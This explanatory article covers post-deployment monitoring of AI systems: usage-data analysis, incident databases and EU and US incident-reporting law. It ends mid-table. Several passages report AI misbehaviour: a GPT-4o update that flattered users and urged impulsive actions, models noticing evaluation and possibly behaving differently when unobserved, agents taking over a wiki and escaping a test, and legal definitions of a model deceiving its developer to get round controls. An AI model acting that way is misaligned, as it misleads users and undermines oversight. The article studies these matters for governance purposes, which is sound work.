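# Post-deployment and post-market monitoring of AI

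## What is monitored after release, and who holds the information

Post-deployment monitoring of AI means collecting information on an AI system's use, behaviour and effects after its release. This information ranges from simple counts, such as how many hospitals run a given language model, to sensitive data, such as the text of a user's conversation with a chatbot. It also includes reports of harm and of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Companies collect some of it to run their products, while researchers, journalists and public bodies gather what they can from outside. Much of the governance research on the subject is about who holds which information and how it could reach people able to act on it.

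The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and review experience from the system's use. The Act calls this duty post-market monitoring, a narrower term than post-deployment monitoring. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally. High-risk systems are those in the Act's list of sensitive uses and those that are safety components of regulated products.

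### What tests before release cannot settle

Before release, developers test a model with prepared questions, ask specialists to attack it and let staff try it out. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why the results imperfectly predict how the model will behave after release. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and real users vary far more than any test set. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that some harms cannot be found in any single answer. For example, a developer learns little about a model's effects on society by giving it school exam questions.

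On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained, and late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that failed to stop the update. The prepared evaluations generally looked good, as did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy (the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice)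 and released the update because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

The A/B test observed the model in real use, but it also failed to reveal the problem. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating, so OpenAI was partly measuring approval in a model it had just trained to win approval. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Flattery may do much more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. Testing the model alone could not have shown how many people were asking for personal advice.

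### What each party in the supply chain can see

Records of how AI models are used are scattered along the supply chain. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a chain that runs from the developer, who produces the model, through the host, whose servers run it, to the application developer, who builds the product, and then to the user. One company may fill several of these positions. OpenAI is the developer, host and application developer for ChatGPT, so it has unusually complete information about its use. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers. In such cases, the developer knows how it trained and tested the model but learns about its use mainly from what the host or customers pass on.

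A host processes every request, so it can count requests by customer or region. It often knows less about what they are for, and its customers expect it not to examine them too closely. For example, the language-learning product Duolingo Max runs on GPT-4. As the application developer, Duolingo receives its learners' data and knows the purpose of each exercise, but it sees data only from its own product. The model's host also processes this data. Duolingo and its learners may expect privacy from the host, but hosts might still analyse such data in anonymous form for safety or commercial reasons.

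Usually only the user knows what happened after the model gave its answer. An employer, for example, knows which applicants it turned away after a screening tool ranked them. Stein and Dunlop also include the people affected, who may have been harmed without knowing that AI was involved. A rejected applicant has no access to the host's records, and the host would not normally hear about the applicant.

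Information about use is less complete for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a cloud company offers such a model as a service, or an application developer runs it on rented servers, a host still has usage data, meaning records or statistics of who uses the model, how much and for what. If a firm or individual runs the model on their own hardware, they are the host and nobody else receives this data. Stein and colleagues expect that collecting data from so many small hosts would be difficult at scale.

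*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, but it has no reliable way to stop people using existing copies of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The download count also does not show how much the model is used, since one copy may sit idle or serve thousands of customers.

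Developers of open-weight models acknowledge this gap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open weights, suggests that developers study abuse of comparable models that a company does host, inspect modified versions that people post publicly, and share warnings with others. According to the paper, these signals may expose a type of misuse but do not close the gap. The problem is somewhat smaller for the largest open-weight models, because they take so much computing power and expertise to run that mostly well-resourced actors can use them privately. The paper also notes that providers of closed models have a limited view of what happens downstream, so the difference in monitoring between open and closed models is one of degree.

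### The 2024 proposal

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developed the idea that governments should collect this scattered information. Its *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) compared the task to compiling inflation statistics, which reduce thousands of prices to a figure that policymakers can use. It suggested measures including the number of users served and the number of documented accidents, and drew on a 2021 paper in which Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to monitor AI development. One concern was relying on companies for information. OpenAI had just withheld the size and training details of GPT-4. Later that year, the institute's *Safe before sale* drew on the approach of the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. Its recommendations included an ombudsman for complaints about AI, disclosure of incidents and near misses along the supply chain,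 and a duty on developers, deployers and hosts to restrict or retire harmful models. In June 2024, *Safe beyond sale* sorted the information into three kinds and examined who held each.

Stein and colleagues kept that division. Integration and model usage information covers which applications build on a model and how heavily different sectors and regions use it. Hosts usually have this information, which can show that a critical sector depends on a single model. Application usage information covers what people do with a product, and comes from logs, user feedback and field tests. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and slower changes such as shifts in employment. Much of it has to come from outside the companies, through surveys of affected people or economic statistics.

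The word "interconnected" in the paper's title refers to two links. One joins the different kinds of information to each other, so that an analyst can trace a reported harm back to a pattern of use. The other joins the information to a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a correction to a model already on the market. The authors also list data points that governments could start to request, with a use and a drawback for each. Four of them give the flavour:

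| Data point | Kind of information | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage by sector, for example requests processed per industry code | Integration and model usage | Finding over-reliance and market concentration in critical sectors | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Intended use of a request, such as CV screening or therapy | Application usage | Directing regulators to the most common uses | The same commercial sensitivity |
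| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Application usage | Research on sycophancy, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; users who know they are sharing are not a typical sample |
| Misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts | Impacts and incidents | Measuring the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies gain a reason to detect less; attackers learn from the figures |

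Of the types of information listed, chat logs are the most likely to have shown outsiders what was wrong with GPT-4o, but the paper calls analyzing them the most privacy-sensitive policy it discusses. Misuse statistics have a different drawback, because a company that searches harder for abuse will find more of it and look worse than a careless rival.

### From usage data to a remedy

CV screening, an example Stein and colleagues use repeatedly, shows how the links could work. Suppose hosts' figures show that one model is heavily used in recruitment, application developers' figures show that the requests are mostly for screening CVs, and several vendors have built on that model. A bias in the model could then cause many employers to reject the same applicants, so this information matters even before anyone complains.

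Suppose 300 rejected job applicants complain about products built on model A and 30 complain about products built on model B (the numbers are invented). If A handled 3 million CVs and B handled 100,000, B is the greater concern, with 3 complaints per 10,000 CVs against 1 for A, even though A drew ten times as many complaints. The amount of use behind such a count is called the denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists its absence among the field's basic problems, because without it an analyst cannot tell a more harmful system from a more widely deployed one.

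Even the corrected rates do not prove discrimination, since many applicants will not know that software ranked them, but an investigator can use them to decide where to look. The investigator can then submit identical CVs under different names and compare the rankings. Outsiders can run such tests, and Stein and colleagues cite a 2024 journalistic investigation that found racial bias in OpenAI's GPT when used as a recruiting tool. If the bias appears in every product built on the model, the model's developer is best placed to fix it. If it appears in only one product, that vendor could remove names from CVs before the model receives them, and a regulator could demand evidence that this worked. Usage and complaint figures from the following months would show whether employers had moved to the corrected version and whether the rate had fallen.

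### The case for government leadership

Little of this happens by default, and Stein and colleagues make four recommendations to governments. The first is to monitor incidents and how they are causally linked to the use of the AI system involved. A government could begin cheaply by having an existing risk unit gather reports of AI harm from public sources, and later add an ombudsman or compulsory reports of major incidents. The second is to set up standing ways to obtain information, through voluntary agreements, laws or independent researchers. Voluntary requests are flexible, but the companies that cooperate may not be representative. For compulsory requests, Stein and colleagues cite Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require data from businesses. The EU's AI Act already mandates some reporting. The third is to then request a first set of data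 points and fund people who can analyse them. The fourth is to support technical tools that make AI use more visible, such as watermarks on AI output, and identifiers and activity logs for AI agents.

The argument that governments should lead monitoring rests largely on the limits of civil-society groups and companies. Civil-society groups have exposed many incidents, but they have limited capacity and little access to company data. Companies have the data and already screen part of it for abuse, but they gain little by sharing it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) supports this last point by showing that usage and impact are among the subjects on which developers disclose least. A government can require reports, receive voluntary ones as a neutral party, and use its authority to follow up on them.

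It is less certain that monitoring AI after release would work well. The supporting evidence comes from other industries, including drug safety and transport, where the paper describes monitoring as "at least partly effective". Accident investigation boards, for instance, sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. This evidence is a reason to try monitoring with AI, but it does not show which form would work, and the paper calls for research on that question.

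Monitoring AI after release costs money. Industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and independent bodies need both funding and access. Attackers can learn from details of incidents and misuse. Competitors can use figures on where AI is spreading to decide which markets to enter, so companies keep these figures private by default, although publishing some of them may encourage useful competition. In other fields where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety.

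Privacy is the hardest of these problems. People type personal matters into chatbots and expect them to stay private, so the paper proposes using logs that users consent to donate, or techniques that remove identities before analysis. A few months earlier, Stein and Dunlop had said more bluntly that government scanning of chats limits political freedom, especially where politics is turning authoritarian. They mentioned the option of monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Their concern weakens the case for government leadership, and better anonymisation only partly addresses it, because citizens may have most reason to fear the body that has the power to demand chat logs.

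The classification has been adopted more widely than the call for governments to lead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring of the most advanced systems as drawing on the three kinds of information in practice. However, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), major regulations and standards still place the main responsibility on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI, using whatever operational data they can access.

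### NIST's narrower definition

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, defines the subject more narrowly. It treats monitoring as the measurement of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, once the system is in at least partial operation. To keep the task manageable, the report leaves out adoption, economic trends and the spread of models through society. It therefore excludes much of what Stein and colleagues call integration information, such as the number of courts that use a model, because this describes the courts rather than the AI system.

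Rao and colleagues began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a session of NIST's AI consortium. These figures add up to 216, though Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and reviewers sorted excerpts and participants' remarks by theme. The NIST report's agreement with *Safe beyond sale* and the 2024 proposal is not independent, because both were among the papers used to start the search, and Merlin Stein, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, commented on drafts.

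The sorting produced six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its service stays consistent across the infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and standards. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers system properties with wide downstream effects, so it includes some of what the definition excluded. An engineer could use the six as a checklist, but they are less useful to a regulator deciding whom to ask for what information. Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" among their open questions.

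Rao and colleagues mainly found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage. They drew on practitioners' testimony and published work, and did not test the methods themselves. Workshop participants said they lacked standards to monitor against and reliable correct answers to compare with a live system's output. Some did not know what to do once they had found an anomaly. Others objected that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Participants in workshops held within weeks of the GPT-4o withdrawal also asked how to monitor for sycophancy, a question the report lists under gaps.

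## How usage and harm are measured, and who sees the data

The companies that run chatbots hold the text of users' conversations, the most detailed record of how people use AI. Reading millions of conversations by hand would be impractical, so some large developers now publish statistics from AI models that read them.

### How Anthropic analyses conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study the use of its Claude models, and which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Suppose a nurse asks Claude to improve her CV for a job at a particular hospital (the example is invented). The analysis has four steps:

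1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The paper calls each answer a facet. Here it might be "revise a CV for a healthcare job". Software works out simpler facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.
2. Software turns each written answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar. The nurse's request lands among other requests for help with CVs.
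3. A model looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system sorts the groups, of which there may be thousands, into broader categories, so that an analyst can start at "job applications" and work down.

Anthropic protects privacy at several stages when it uses a model to summarise user conversations. It instructs the model to omit private information when describing each conversation and again when summarising a group of conversations. It discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A model then reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private details, including details that could identify a 15-person business.

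Because the output is free text, Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what published results can reveal about any one person. They relied on tests instead, and found no private information in the final groups from 5,000 conversations. In another test, on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, the system put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, although real conversations are probably messier. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is a poor reason for a large developer to skip this analysis.

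Anthropic also uses the system to enforce its rules, with weaker privacy protections that let a few staff see small groups and trace results back to accounts. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. The company also found that its automatic safety filters often flagged CV advice and Dungeons & Dragons statistics as harmful, while missing translations of sexually explicit text.

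The method looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also does not show what users did afterwards. The wording of the questions affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, however small. The instructions for naming groups of conversations also slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. A large group with an alarming title is therefore a reason to investigate, but its size is not a count of people harmed.

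### What the companies' figures show

Anthropic uses this system for its Economic Index, a recurring report on the use of Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier.

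In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched from one-week samples to sampling some conversations every day. A single week can be misleading. For example, on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

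The June edition also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users, which brings it closer to measuring effects. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than those who worked alongside it. The respondents were far from typical workers, as about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Their answers are also self-assessments, so the survey may miss skill loss that respondents haven't noticed.

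OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Automated classifiers sorted a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives a sample of 1.5 million conversations, while a Harvard summary gives about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations.

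OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly under the name OpenAI Signals. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests in the October 2026 data. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) adds that practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%, while coding help makes up only 4.6%. These numbers do not quite match the earlier study, in which work had already dropped below 30% by mid-2025. The classification or the sample may have changed.

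Neither company's users represent AI users in general. In Anthropic's 2024 sample, web and mobile app development alone made up over 10% of conversations, more than twice the current share of all coding help on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) explains that the main Signals data cover only accounts that individuals manage. An employer screening CVs through a business account would therefore not appear in them, though OpenAI publishes a separate dataset on adoption by industry and business function. Both companies mostly publish shares and rankings, which don't give the total usage needed to calculate a rate of complaints.

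OpenAI has once published figures much closer to harm. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model responds to people in distress. The company estimated how many users show signs of distress in a given week, and the news report *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* lists the results:

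| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives the total of more than 800 million weekly users and reports that OpenAI called conversations about suicide extremely rare and hard to measure. If they are that rare, even a small rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the estimate. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know what happened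 to these users and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Still, the figures give outsiders an idea of how many people a faulty update could reach.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can study conversations that users donate. For the WildChat dataset, researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats, and collected about a million. Anyone can read them, so a researcher can check whether a model classified a conversation correctly. But the sample is skewed, as other donated logs are. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that some research questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users.

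Official business surveys have better samples but much less detail. The US Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses about AI since 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. Such surveys include firms that use no AI, which do not appear in a developer's own records. But they do not count requests, and a manager filling in the form may not know which AI tools staff use.

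Chat logs and business surveys contain little information about AI agents, which use software tools to act on a user's behalf. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined the tools instead. Many developers publish these tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a public registry for MCP servers, small programs that each package one or more tools. Removing duplicates and invalid entries reduced the 73,338 results to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools.

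A model then sorted the tools into those that only read data, those that help an agent reason, and those that take actions that change something, such as editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the model's labels. Stein could also obtain monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers. The share of downloads that went to tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. About half of the downloads whose location Stein could identify came from the United States. The figure for China is less certain because the paper gives both 5% and 11%.

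Downloads are a weak measure of use because developers may install a tool and never run it, and the counts leave out ready-made connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot. Stein suggests that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The data can still provide an early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same function into their chatbots. The institute also tested the method with the UK's financial authorities to track tools that let agents make payments.

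### Why incident databases do not give a rate of harm

Two public collections try to record harm directly. People submit entries to the AI Incident Database, usually based on news coverage. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically gathers news about AI from around the world. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that both mostly contain news events about all kinds of AI systems. It cites incident 1075 in the AI Incident Database, from May 2025, in which New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, so the entry doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes.

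Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The increase may reflect more harm, more interest in AI among journalists, or more submissions to the database. Even a complete count would not account for how much AI was used. If AI use doubled over the year, a 56% rise in incidents would mean 22% fewer incidents per use.

News coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o affected many users at once and produced funny and shocking screenshots, while a fault that affects only a small group makes a poor news story. Incident databases show what can go wrong, and a single well-documented case may justify an investigation. But they are unreliable for judging whether AI is becoming safer or which company's products are most harmful.

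Posts on social media can reveal some changes sooner. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Analysts could have spotted this growth almost as it happened, but without usage data they could not have estimated how common such use was.

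### Who receives the data

Outsiders get most of their usage data from what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The index had revised its questions, so greater secrecy may not explain the whole fall. The index also predates some newer releases, such as OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (October 2026), which added data that anyone can download and reuse, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

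Companies choose what to publish. They decide which questions to ask and which customers to include, and they can stop at any time. Some of the published results are unflattering. OpenAI released its distress figures, and Anthropic described the failures of its own safety filters. But outsiders cannot know what the companies have found and not published. Nearly all the regular releases also concern work and adoption, which are useful topics for economists but reveal little about harm.

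Companies can reply that they must protect users' privacy. This is a strong argument against handing over chat logs but a weaker one against sharing statistics. In 2026, Anthropic gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from summaries that Anthropic planned to publish. The laboratory identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes. One test cannot prove that such summaries are safe, but it suggests that companies could share much more than they do without exposing individuals.

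Protecting trade secrets is the other common reason for withholding data, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. This is a reasonable argument against publishing customer lists or detailed sales by region. It is less convincing as an argument against sharing them with a statistics office, since such offices routinely collect sensitive figures from competing firms and publish only the totals.

Another option is to let independent researchers choose the questions. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies designed by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only grouped results, but were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations, whereas earlier research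 had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

Anthropic still controlled much of the process. It picked research groups it already knew, left out business customers and had the final say on what data to share. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. The researchers could not check these decisions against the conversations, though all of them may have been sensible. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme.

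Governments could instead require companies to provide data. Statistics offices with powers like Britain's could in principle make companies that host AI models report how many requests come from each sector. Companies could then no longer choose the questions or stop reporting when the answers became awkward. No government used such a power to obtain the developers' data described above.

Governments also have voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. The announced purpose was testing, which does not require records of how customers use the models. The UK institute relied on download counts, which suggests that it had no comprehensive data on how often agents use their tools. Rao and colleagues also list a lack of information sharing among the main obstacles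 to monitoring. Governments can download the companies' public statistics, but it is unclear whether any government regularly receives usage data that the public does not.

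## What the law makes companies report

Three articles of the EU's AI Act require companies to track AI products after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Only Article 55 has much practical effect so far, because in 2026 the EU postponed rules that the other two depend on.

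### Monitoring plans for high-risk systems

The Act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use, so a company that sells a CV-screening tool will have to monitor its performance for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72*, an online edition of the current text, describes the steps. The vendor writes a monitoring plan and keeps it with the tool's technical documentation. It then collects and analyses data, from employers or elsewhere, to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also examine how the tool interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. Police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data.

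Article 72 has no reporting deadline because the vendor does not have to send its monitoring data to anyone. The vendor uses the data to decide whether the tool needs correcting, and an authority that wants to see it has to ask. The article also does not mention how much the tool is used. A monitoring plan could cover accuracy in detail but leave out how many applicants the tool ranked, which is needed to turn a count of complaints into a rate.

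The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, loosened the rules on the monitoring plan's format. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, while the amended Act calls for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives companies more flexibility, but regulators may find that plans differ from vendor to vendor, which would make them harder to compare. Firms that already monitor their products under certain EU safety laws, and some financial institutions, may add the AI elements to their existing plans.

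### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition is in Article 3(49), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in a marked-up text of the whole law. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it is both serious and irreversible
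- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. For example, an employer may reject an applicant because of a screening tool's ranking, even though the tool itself rejects no one. The part on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious", so a single case of unlawful discrimination might qualify. The part on infrastructure is much narrower because the disruption must be irreversible, and engineers can usually reverse a power cut. The definition excludes near misses because one of the listed harms must have occurred.

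Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague or undefined, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, and the Commission released a draft in September. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), under the draft, harm to property is judged partly by how permanent the damage is, and harm to the environment by existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and the guidance still appears to be a draft.

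### Reporting incidents in high-risk systems

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states), 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

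Suppose an employer in Spain discovers on 1 March 2028 that its screening tool has been unlawfully ranking women below equally qualified men. The vendor must tell the Spanish market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, by 16 March. In some cases the report goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the tool in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

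This process depends on someone noticing the bias. A rejected applicant cannot see how the tool ranked everyone else, and the employer may see only a plausible shortlist. Article 72 is meant to help, since a vendor that compares rankings across many employers is more likely to notice it. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so a patient's injury would have to be reported under the separate rules for devices.

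### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), less than a week before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

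The amended Article 113, which sets the dates when the Act's rules start to apply, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the same schedule. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the requirements that vendors must check their systems against under Article 72. This most likely means that no company yet has to prepare a monitoring plan or file an Article 73 report, although the amended Act does not say so explicitly.

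Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But a screening tool that a vendor launches for private employers in November 2027 and then leaves largely unchanged could stay outside both duties indefinitely.

### Reporting incidents in general-purpose models

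Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover.

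The Act doesn't specify how many days companies have to file these reports. The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance, gives them two days to report disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for most other harms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. The Commission has also published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has given assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

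Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Companies do not have to report near misses, but they must consider them when identifying risks and deciding whether their safeguards are still adequate. The Code suggests methods for monitoring after release, such as watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use.

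Two incidents from 2026 show how much the threshold leaves to a company's judgement. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company filed a serious incident report, although nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

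### California and New York

In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of a test.

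California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
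- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but give developers less time. Both take effect at the start of 2027.

| | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
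|---|---|---|---|
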